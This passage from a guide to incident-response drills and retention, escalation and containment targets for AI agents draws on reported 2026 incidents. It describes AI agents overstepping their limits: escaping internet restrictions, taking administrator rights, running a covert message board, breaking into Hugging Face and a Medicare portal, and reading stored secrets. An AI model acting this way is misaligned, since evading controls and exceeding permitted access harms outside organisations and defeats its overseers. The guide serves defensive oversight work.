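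The log also included the model's instructions. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Pulse of NH, the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Without the instructions, investigators could not have told whether the model had broken a clear rule or done something the rules didn't cover.

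Other publicised cases took as long or longer. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the organisations had not noticed the activity, so it would probably have gone undetected without the stored transcripts. TechRadar is the source for the other two delays in the table.

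| Event | Delay | Would a 30-day log survive? | Would a 90-day log survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, until Anthropic found it | 72 days | No | Yes |
| False police tip, until police learned of it | 81 days | No | Yes, with 9 days left |
| OpenAI's breach in Australia, until it notified the country | 84 days | No | Yes, with 6 days left |
| Earliest April incident, until Anthropic found it | 85 to 114 days | No | Perhaps |
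| Breach of three companies by Google's Gemini in May, until Google confirmed it | About four months | No | No |

Long delays are more likely to make the news, so these cases don't show how long the delay typically is. They do show that 30 days of logs is not enough for some incidents and that 90 days leaves little margin. The affected organisation usually needs to keep logs longer than the agent's operator does, because it may not learn of the incident until the operator tells it.

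Each company can estimate its minimum retention period from its slowest way of detecting errors. If the shop's accountants check all refunds at the end of each quarter and take two weeks, an error on the first day of a 92-day quarter could remain hidden for 106 days. The shop might keep full traces of its refund agent for 120 days. It should also let responders suspend deletion as soon as they suspect a problem, since the oldest entries will otherwise keep expiring during the investigation.

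A drill can test whether logs are kept for as long as the written policy requires. The facilitator chooses a run that is 106 days old and gives the testers the same twelve questions. If the policy requires 120 days but one tool's log expires after 14, the drill will show that the log is missing.

### Privacy and cost

Keeping every conversation for four months creates a larger store of personal data for someone to steal or misuse. Sidhu and colleagues recognise that full traceability can increase the risk to privacy, but that collecting less data can make an incident harder to trace. They recommend granting access by role and recording each access.

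Retention in tiers reduces the conflict. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period for complete logs, with longer storage for an investigation or for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. Combining the two, the shop could use these invented periods:

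| Tier | Contents | Period | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Run number, times, tools, order numbers, amounts, versions, credential names and a hash of the full trace | Two years | Security and finance staff |
| Full trace | Prompts, outputs, complete tool results and memory | 120 days | Two named investigators |
| Hold | Full traces of runs under investigation | Until the case closes | Investigators on the case |

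The hash lets an investigator confirm that a full trace from another source matches the one the shop recorded. The outline needs access limits too, because its order numbers can be traced to customers, which makes them personal data.

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost for a text-based agent. If the shop handles 20,000 runs a day and a full trace averages 50 kilobytes, it adds one gigabyte a day, or 120 gigabytes over 120 days. Two years of outlines at two kilobytes each add about 29 gigabytes. But a browsing agent that saves ten megabytes of screenshots per run would need 24 terabytes for the same number of runs over 120 days, so the shop might keep only the screenshots from steps that submit or change something.

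Deciding which agents need the longer period is harder. Anthropic's agent was producing example tasks on random web pages, which few people would have classed as high-risk. A better criterion than an agent's intended purpose is whether it can send, submit or change anything outside the company. An agent that can only read internal documents might need just 30 days.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a contract forbids keeping any conversations. If the contract still allows the shop to keep the outline, the testers could answer nine of the twelve questions once the shop had fixed its remaining gaps, but not questions 1, 2 and 4.

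## What drills show about policy and authority

In the duplicate-refund drill, the incident lead spent nine minutes finding out who could approve a stop, while the shop lost another $540. Either the shop had no rule for this or she couldn't find it, so better logs would not have helped her.

Some rules are missing, for example when nobody has decided whether split refunds count as an incident. Others contradict each other, as when the security policy lets the on-call engineer revoke any credential but the payments policy requires finance to approve the revocation. A rule can also be unusable because it depends on something responders don't have at the time, such as the total loss or a manager who is on a plane. To tell these problems apart, the observer notes each important decision, who made it, what that person knew and which rule they relied on. After the drill, the observer asks to see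 the rule in writing.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is the best public material on such decisions. The missing rules and drill questions below are inferences from it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face timeline

In the table, ExploitGym is the hacking test behind the incident, and Artifactory is a package service written by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own internal copy of Artifactory, which the agents turned into a message board and a route to the internet.

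| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights on Artifactory and scanned the research network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
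| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack it had just disclosed affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Followed up an alert, stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face |

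### What counts as an incident

The team that saw an agent online in late May had to decide whether to tell any incident responders. As far as the team could see, nothing had broken and no outsider had complained. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, if anyone.

OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer looks for an attacker and finds none, while a researcher sees a model cheating on a test, which is common. Even the categories NIST proposed that same month would have missed an agent that gets online and hurts nobody, because the first requires an adversary and the second requires harm. The US agencies' definition of a near miss would probably cover this case, but they didn't publish that until October.

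The missing rule is a threshold that a researcher can apply without judging harm. For example, if an agent crosses a boundary set for it, staff could report it to the on-call security engineer the same day. OpenAI says it is writing escalation triggers of this kind for unauthorised coordination between agents or runs and for attempts to get around boundaries.

A published policy doesn't fill this gap by itself. Two days after the late-May observation, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework explaining how its safety practices align with Californian and European rules. Such a document can be sound and still not specify whom a researcher should call about an odd trace. A drill tests whether a researcher who sees such a trace, with no alert attached, reports it, and whether the report reaches the person who would lead a response.

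### Who may stop a valuable run

The on-call staff already knew when they gave their advice on 27 June that the agents behind the scan were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, this was one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not the target of the test. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue, but a sensible one would be that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a scan may look like expected behavior, and stopping the evaluation would waste expensive work. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security practitioners recommend thresholds for scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls. A hacking test would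 constantly trigger a threshold based only on the type of activity, so the threshold also has to specify where the activity takes place.

The word "advised" also doesn't make clear who had the authority to decide. The missing rule would specify who can stop the run, and whether that person must prove it is dangerous or its owner must prove it is safe. OpenAI has since chosen the second approach for its most severe alerts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive.

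This rule might not have stopped the June run. The scan was real, so the rule, read literally, required a pause if the alert counted as severe. But an engineer could also call a scan by a hacking test a false positive. A drill can test the wording by giving the same alert to several on-call engineers separately and comparing their decisions.

Drills should also take place outside office hours. 27 June was a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

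### Who has to see the evidence

On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account on Artifactory, along with added software and changed settings. They classified the incident as a compromised server, which was correct but incomplete. They repaired the server, and OpenAI reports that rebuilding it wiped the message board as a side effect.

According to OpenAI, the people leading the response and deciding what to repair did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May.

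A handover rule would require the incident lead to check earlier alerts on the same system and bring in someone who studies model behaviour. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join the response to such incidents.

To test this, the facilitator can split the evidence as it was in reality. One researcher gets the May observation, the on-call engineer gets the June alert, and the incident lead gets the July outage. The facilitator then checks whether the lead learns about the message board before declaring the incident contained.

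### Who approves a restart

Before evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, removed a shared credential from new research work and reported a flaw to JFrog. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached a public website. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for.

Jake Williams, a practitioner quoted by IANS, calls the failure to add monitoring after the compromise "nothing short of negligence". That is a harsh verdict from someone outside the company, but even without hindsight, responders had reason enough to watch the service's replacement closely, because they knew on 5 July that agents had taken over the original.

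The missing rule would set the evidence needed to restart, and someone who isn't waiting for the results would apply it. OpenAI became stricter after 20 July. It began clearing each type of work separately and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. In a drill, the facilitator can play a research manager with a deadline who asks to restart tomorrow morning. The drill shows who can refuse and what they would need to see before agreeing.

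### When an outsider reports the attack first

OpenAI had no decision to make during the intrusion of 11–13 July because it did not know of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Its first opportunity to make one came on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that appeared to use a security-research harness. OpenAI ran hacking agents itself, but its first question to Hugging Face was whether its own data was safe.

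A rule could require any company that runs such agents to search its own logs when somebody reports an attack by unidentified agents. The drill tests whether a security team that reads a disclosure like this one thinks to search. But hindsight is also most tempting here, because Hugging Face itself didn't know which model was responsible.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face, so this time they acted on internal evidence alone. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI dates its initial containment to 20 July, when it blocked the evaluation from running at all.

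Stopping one evaluation didn't stop the models behind it. On 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work with the model family involved, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. A drill can test this by asking a responder to stop every run of a given model and prove that none is still running.

### What hindsight adds

A drill might not have prevented the breach. If staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, they might have restarted it a few days later with the same repairs they made in July, which the agents got around within a day. A drill would also have needed to include something like the message board, which few people would have thought to invent.

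The timeline also omits alerts that staff dismissed correctly. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI has not answered how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary in the past year. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the June alert stood out or looked like dozens of others.

OpenAI is also the main source on its own decisions. It asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent review, but Forlini reports that this covered only 7 to 13 July. The observation in May, the advice in June and the repairs of 5 July all came before that period. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

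### Who tells outsiders

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but the notification caused more trouble.

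Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order the documents tabled in parliament, which show two delays. OpenAI's security team documented the access by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send an email. The first delay is mostly a failure of detection, but the second is a question of authority, because OpenAI knew what had happened and hadn't told the people affected.

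The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it the following afternoon during their daily check. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called how it gave notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

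OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and reads much like a report under the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it discovers in other people's software. There is no evidence that staff were following the policy. Engineers can receive a report of a flaw and fix it, but a notice that an agent has already been inside a government system has to reach someone who can take the system offline and brief a minister.

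In another case OpenAI seems to have had no suitable rule for disclosure. Its agents had written to outside websites, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident publicly and promised a reporting framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category.

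The Australian side had gaps too. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the impact low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until 19 September. That day someone in the responsible minister's office asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He said he had not, because his team had concentrated on verification and mitigation.

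The low rating was probably fair as a measure of damage to data, but it did not account for who the intruder was. The minister's office cared a great deal that it was a foreign company's AI agent. A severity scale can include a second trigger, such as "the first incident of its kind", that escalates a case however small the damage.

An organisation can rehearse both sending and receiving a notification. To practise sending, it picks a run that touched somebody else's system and asks the responders for the recipient's name and phone number, and for the person who can approve the message. The responders should count the notice as delivered only when a person has acknowledged it. To practise receiving, the organisation sends a labelled test notice to its own public security inbox on a Friday evening and checks when somebody with authority reads it.

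### When the forensic tools refuse

A supplier's rules can also block an incident response. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it sent its logs to leading commercial models. The analysis involved many real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The company estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The company advises others to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

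In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argues that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way past these guardrails. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models, but according to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face was brought in only once the investigation of the break-in was under way. A company that wants such access should apply before an incident.

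The refund trace wouldn't reveal this problem, because it contains nothing that looks like an attack. At least one drill a year should therefore use the log of a real intrusion, with live keys removed. Responders should give it to the same tool, through the same account, that they would use in an emergency. If the tool refuses, the timekeeper records how long the switch to the backup takes and who approves it. Company policy may forbid unapproved models, in which case the responders have to break either that policy or the response plan. A model that never refuses can still be wrong, so the facilitator should also check the backup model's findings against the answer key.

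### Dividing duties with vendors

The Artifactory incident shows why a company needs to divide these duties in advance. JFrog wrote the software and could patch its flaws, but OpenAI ran this copy, so only OpenAI could take it offline. After other incidents during outside testing, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with its partners on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and who notifies whom.

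A shop that buys its refund agent from a vendor needs a similar agreement. The shop should be able to stop its own refunds without the vendor's permission. Only the vendor can withdraw a faulty version from all its customers, so the shop needs an emergency number and the title of the person who can authorize this. The shop should tell its customers about wrong payments, because it knows them. Before a restart, the vendor should state in writing what it has changed, and the shop should decide whether that is enough. During a drill, the shop can ring the emergency number and ask whoever answers what they are allowed to do.

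### From a finding to a rule

After the duplicate-refund drill, the shop might be tempted to write "clarify who can approve a stop" in its list of repairs. That only restates the problem. A usable rule needs a threshold that responders can check with the information they have, an owner who may act without asking, and a deputy who takes over if the owner doesn't answer. For the shop, it could read:

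*If two orders show duplicate refunds, or nobody can explain an alert within ten minutes of acknowledging it, the on-call engineer stops all refund runs. If the engineer hasn't acknowledged the page within five minutes, the support shift manager takes over. Neither needs approval.*

The three complaints at minute 65 of the drill would have met this threshold. A stop order at that point would have come 14 minutes before the lead's, and if everything afterwards had taken just as long, the shop would have lost $840 less.

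The threshold is deliberately low because a mistaken stop is cheap. Suppose each delayed refund costs the shop $5 in extra support work. At 40 refunds an hour, a needless one-hour stop costs *C* = $200, while an hour of duplicate refunds costs *L* = $3,600. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, stopping is cheaper on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*) = 200 / 3,800 ≈ 5%.

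Pausing a valuable training run loses far more, so the threshold for a pause may be higher. But the team that owns the run bears that loss, while an outsider such as Hugging Face may suffer the harm if the run continues. If that team makes the decision, it is therefore likely to set the threshold too high.

The same method produces rules for the other decisions. All the entries below are invented.

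| Decision | Threshold | Owner | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate a near miss | A control refuses a request and the agent tries to get around it | Agent owner, the same day | On-call engineer |
| Declare an incident | The agent gets around a control, or two orders show the same wrong payment | On-call engineer | Support shift manager |
| Notify outsiders | The agent entered a system it had no permission to use, or customers were paid wrongly | Lawyer | Incident lead |
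| Approve a restart | The team can explain the cause, and the new control catches the original trace | Head of payments | Finance director |

The near-miss threshold excludes an agent that only repeats a request after a timeout. Most tool errors are harmless retries, and staff would soon ignore a rule that escalated all of them.

The rules name owners and deputies by role, so they still work when somebody leaves. Each deputy needs working access as well as a title. The easiest way to check this is to have the deputy run the next drill without the owner, using a trace that neither has seen. Before that drill, the shop should compare the new rules with its existing policies. If the payments policy still requires finance to approve revoking a credential, the security engineer will again have to choose between two rules.

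## Setting operational targets from drill results

The shop's new rule gives the on-call engineer ten minutes to explain an alert before stopping refunds, but so far that number is a guess. The shop can use a drill to measure response times and compare them with the harm it is willing to accept. The method below is based mostly on reasoning and is applied to the invented duplicate-refund drill. The OpenAI dates come from a real AI incident, and the criticism of averages comes from software operations.

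### Five times, each with a start and a stop

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Refund drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First harmful action | First alert | 50 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | First alert | A named person accepts the alert | 8 minutes |
| Time to contain | First harmful action | The harm has stopped and the agent has lost the access behind it | 91 minutes |
| Time to reconstruct | Containment | Responders can cite a record for each step the agent took | 149 minutes |
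| Time to notify | Responders first have grounds to think an outsider must be told | A person at the receiving organisation acknowledges the notice | Not measured |

The time to contain includes the time to detect, so adding up the column would count the detection time twice. The drill produced no figure for time to notify because the lawyer sent her drafts only to the facilitator.

These definitions are a choice, although the one for containment has some support. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of how attackers can exploit AI agents, also measures time to containment from the start of the incident, whether an operator or an automatic switch stops the agent.

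### How the start date changes the result

OpenAI's technical report dates initial containment of the Hugging Face incident to 20 July 2026. The time to containment depends on the starting event. It was one day from the last alert, nine days from the start of the intrusion, 23 days from the 27 June alert and 55 days from when a team saw an agent online in late May. It also depends on which event counts as the end, because OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July and was still finding copies of the model on 29 July.

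| Clock starts | First runs stopped, 19 July | Evaluation blocked, 20 July | Last known version shut down, 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team observes an agent online, about 26 May | 54 days | 55 days | 64 days |
| Alert about a network scan, 27 June | 22 days | 23 days | 32 days |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 8 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| Final alert, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | 1 day | 10 days |

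Every figure in the table correctly describes the same response. The nine-day figure comes closest to the definition of time to contain used here, since it runs from the first harm at Hugging Face until nobody could start the evaluation again. The one-day figure describes how OpenAI's responders performed after the final alert reached them. The counts from May and June include weeks before the intrusion, so they measure how long OpenAI had early warnings without acting on them effectively. Before a drill, an organisation should write down which events start and end the measurement, or it will be tempted afterwards to choose the pair that makes it look best.

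### From tolerable harm to a time limit

A target should start from the harm an organisation can accept. If losses grow at a steady rate *r* and the largest acceptable loss is *H*, the time allowed from the first harmful action to containment is

*T* = *H* / *r*.

The duplicate refunds cost the shop $60 a minute. If its finance director will accept a loss of $5,000, the time limit is *T* = 5,000 / 60, or about 83 minutes. The team took 91 minutes in the drill, a loss of $5,460, so it missed the limit by about eight minutes.

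An average day is a poor basis for the limit. If the agent issues 60 refunds an hour in the busiest season, still averaging $90, the shop loses $90 a minute and has only 55 minutes before it loses $5,000. The shop should also decide whether the $5,000 includes money it expects customers to return.

When harm happens in steps, the useful limit on response time is the time until the first step that nobody can undo. On 19 July, OpenAI's final alert came at 12:03 UTC, and its agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43. If responders had known what to pause, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come at least 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. But they might not have known, because OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

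For some actions, the acceptable number of failures is zero. If the shop can't tolerate a single email that reveals a customer's medical details, no response time is short enough, so a person or a separate program has to approve each email before it goes out.

### Dividing the allowance

The shop next divides its time among the stages of the response, and it should plan for the slowest likely case in each. An hourly check of the accounts found the fault after 50 minutes, but a fault that begins just after a check can go unnoticed for 60. That delay would have brought the total to 101 minutes and $6,060.

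| Stage | Drill | New limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 minutes | 15 minutes | Check the accounts every 15 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | Pass the page to the support shift manager after five minutes |
| Decision | 21 minutes | 10 minutes | Stop refunds if nobody can explain the alert |
| Shutdown | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | Revoke the credential without waiting to see whether closing the tool works |
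| Total | 91 minutes | 45 minutes | |

In 45 minutes, the shop loses $2,700 on an ordinary day and $4,050 in the busiest season, both within the loss limit. The time limit for acknowledgement is longer than the time recorded in the drill because it allows for an engineer who never answers.

Detection is the cheapest stage to shorten. A fault that starts at a random moment goes undetected for 30 minutes on average with hourly checks, and for seven and a half minutes with checks every 15 minutes. The more frequent checks save $1,350 per incident and cost little more than some computing time, plus any extra false alarms. A second engineer on every shift might cut acknowledgement from eight minutes to three, which would save $300 per incident but cost a salary. The decision rule is also inexpensive, since the shop only has to write it down and train people to use it.

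Each limit needs an owner who can affect it, so the person who maintains the check should answer for the time to detect.

### When people are too slow

With these limits, people take up to 45 minutes to contain a fault, so they can't be sure of keeping the loss below $5,000 if it grows faster than about $111 a minute, or 74 duplicate refunds an hour. If the agent issued 40 refunds a minute instead of 40 an hour, the loss would reach $5,000 in 83 seconds. The stop would have to be automatic, and the check would have to sit inside the payment tool, because a check that runs every 15 minutes could let $54,000 of losses build up between runs.

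Automatic stops also interrupt legitimate work. A check every 15 minutes runs about 35,000 times a year, so if one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, the shop has 35 needless stops. If each stop keeps refunds off for an hour, it costs $200, for a total of $7,000 a year. If the shop also has two real faults a year, and automatic stops act 30 minutes sooner than people would on each, they save only $3,600.

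The balance changes if the automatic stop is a pause that a person can lift. When someone reviews each pause within 20 minutes, the false alarms cost about $2,300 a year, less than the stop saves. A faster agent raises both sums in proportion, so speed alone doesn't change which is larger. But it also raises the loss from a single fault, which can exceed the limit before anyone reads the page.

### OpenAI's 30-minute commitment

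OpenAI set itself two 30-minute targets after the Hugging Face incident. For its monitors of models' written reasoning, its technical report gives "a goal of issuing a notification within 30 minutes" after concerning activity surfaces. Under the pause rule for severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes from the page to rule out a false positive.

The pause rule is weaker than CyberScoop reported. According to OpenAI, people carry out the pause, and the automatic backstop was still unfinished. The two periods can add up to an hour, excluding the time before a monitor detects a problem. On 11 July, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server and shared live credentials with one another 26 minutes later. A notification that took the full half-hour would have arrived too late to prevent the sharing, although OpenAI maintains that its new monitoring would have raised an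 alert more than a day earlier.

A real test came within a month, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), citing OpenAI's report, adds that the run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Forkast counts the same two and a half hours from the flag itself, so here too the start event differs between accounts.

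If the alert was severe enough for the pause rule to apply, the response missed its deadline by about two hours. Detection was quick, and most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, discusses the episode alongside a push by US lawmakers for AI kill switches, but a kill switch could fail in the same way if nobody tests it.

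The shop should therefore assume that an automatic stop can fail. The on-call engineer checks within two minutes that payments have stopped and, if they haven't, revokes the credential by hand. A facilitator can rehearse this by disabling the automatic stop in the copied system without telling the responders. Dehghantanha also recommends periodic "fire-drills", in which engineers trigger a safe, detectable fault, such as an endless loop, and time the automatic switch.

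### Other measures for agents

Dehghantanha's survey proposes several measures that an organisation can calculate from traces. Most of them describe the agent rather than the people who respond to it:

- The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy.
- The policy adherence rate is the share of all its executed actions that comply with policy.
- The out-of-role action rate is the share of actions that fall outside the tools and parameters its role allows.
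- Privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input, such as a customer's message, to a privileged action, such as a payment.
- The retrieval risk score is a weighted average of the risk in the documents an agent has retrieved.
- Cost-exploit susceptibility is the money an organisation can expect to lose to a given attacker over a fixed period.

Cost-exploit susceptibility is closest to the harm-based target because it gives a loss per hour. The survey calls for both the worst-case and the expected loss, and using both also makes sense for faults that don't involve an attacker.

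Patch half-life measures how quickly the organisation applies a repair. It is the time from the repair's release until half of the vulnerable deployments have received it. If the shop runs 200 copies of its agent and 100 still have the fault six hours after the release, the half-life is six hours. This figure doesn't measure how long the slowest copies take, and one unrepaired copy can go on paying refunds, so the shop should also record when the last copy receives the repair.

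The survey defines these measures and describes how to test them, but it doesn't give target values. Each organisation still has to work out its limits from its own losses.

### Legal deadlines as outer limits

Reporting laws set deadlines for notification, mostly for companies that develop AI models. None of the deadlines in this table is a reasonable target for containment. At $60 a minute, 15 days of duplicate refunds would cost the shop about $1.3 million.

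| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 if the incident may have caused a death; 2 for widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of those models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025 |
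| California, SB 53 | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | All frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The Article 73 deadlines run from the moment a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the two-day rule. The European Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start, but the EU's Digital Omnibus then moved the duties for high-risk systems to later dates, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Article 73 covers only those systems, so the delay probably postpones its reporting duty in practice. If a company that uses a high-risk system can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to that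 company, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A drill can simulate this by making the vendor unreachable.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that providers of general-purpose models must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A team that meets the first deadline therefore still needs to reconstruct the incident for these later reports.

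Under California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Such incidents include loss of control and deliberate evasion of safeguards, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The statute places the reporting duty on any frontier developer, although Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

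New York's duty also covers all frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under her earlier signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour clock starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company could take weeks to make that determination and still report on time, so its drills should also time the period from the first alert to the determination. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists only four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The lawyer in a drill can fill these in while being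 timed. Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A short deadline can also produce a poor report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, recommends against timelines too short for thorough analysis. It also cautions regulators not to assume that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond.

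OpenAI has added a voluntary timetable for disclosing incidents to the public, and any employee can now flag a suspected incident for review. The timetable allows six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which cites Fried and Sabin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Larger investigations can take longer, and they probably include the incidents outsiders most want to hear about.

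### What four drills can prove

Suppose the shop holds four drills in a year and contains the fault within its limit every time. If the drills are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of four successes is *p*⁴. Setting *p*⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.47, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 47%. With three successes in four, the lower bound falls to about 25%.

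| Success rate to demonstrate | Consecutive successes needed | Years of quarterly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 29 | 7.25 |
| 95% | 59 | 14.75 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because many of the same people take part in each drill and learn from one to the next. After seven years, the shop will also have replaced both the agent and most of the team.

In a survey, Dehghantanha suggests reporting the median and the slow tail of containment times. Four drills can give a rough median but almost no information about the tail. The slowest of four has only a 19% chance of being at least as slow as the true 95th percentile, the time that one response in twenty exceeds. Dehghantanha also suggests resampling the results to get a confidence interval, but resampling four drills can't produce a time slower than the slowest one.

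The shop can get more data by testing the stages separately. It can replay hundreds of traces through a monitor to measure detection and run the automatic stop in an isolated copy every night. Twenty-nine successful nights in a row would support a claim that the stop is 90% reliable, if the tests vary enough to count as independent. Data on human decisions remains scarce. The shop would do best to treat a missed target in a quarterly drill as a problem to investigate, and four passes as a reason to make the next drill harder.

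### Why average repair times mislead

Software teams have long reported mean time to repair, the average length of their outages. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, criticised the practice in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). He simulated changes in response times using real incident data and found that chance variation could hide a genuine improvement or suggest one that had not happened.

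Suppose a team has ten incidents in a year and contains nine of them in 20 minutes each and the tenth in 900. Its mean containment time is 108 minutes. If it contains all ten of the next year's incidents in 20 minutes each, the mean falls by 81%, although the team may be no better at handling a hard case.

The mean can also rise when things improve. If an automatic stop prevents the nine easy incidents, only the hard one remains and the mean becomes 900 minutes. In drills, the mean also depends on how hard a trace the facilitator chooses, and an easier trace will lower it.

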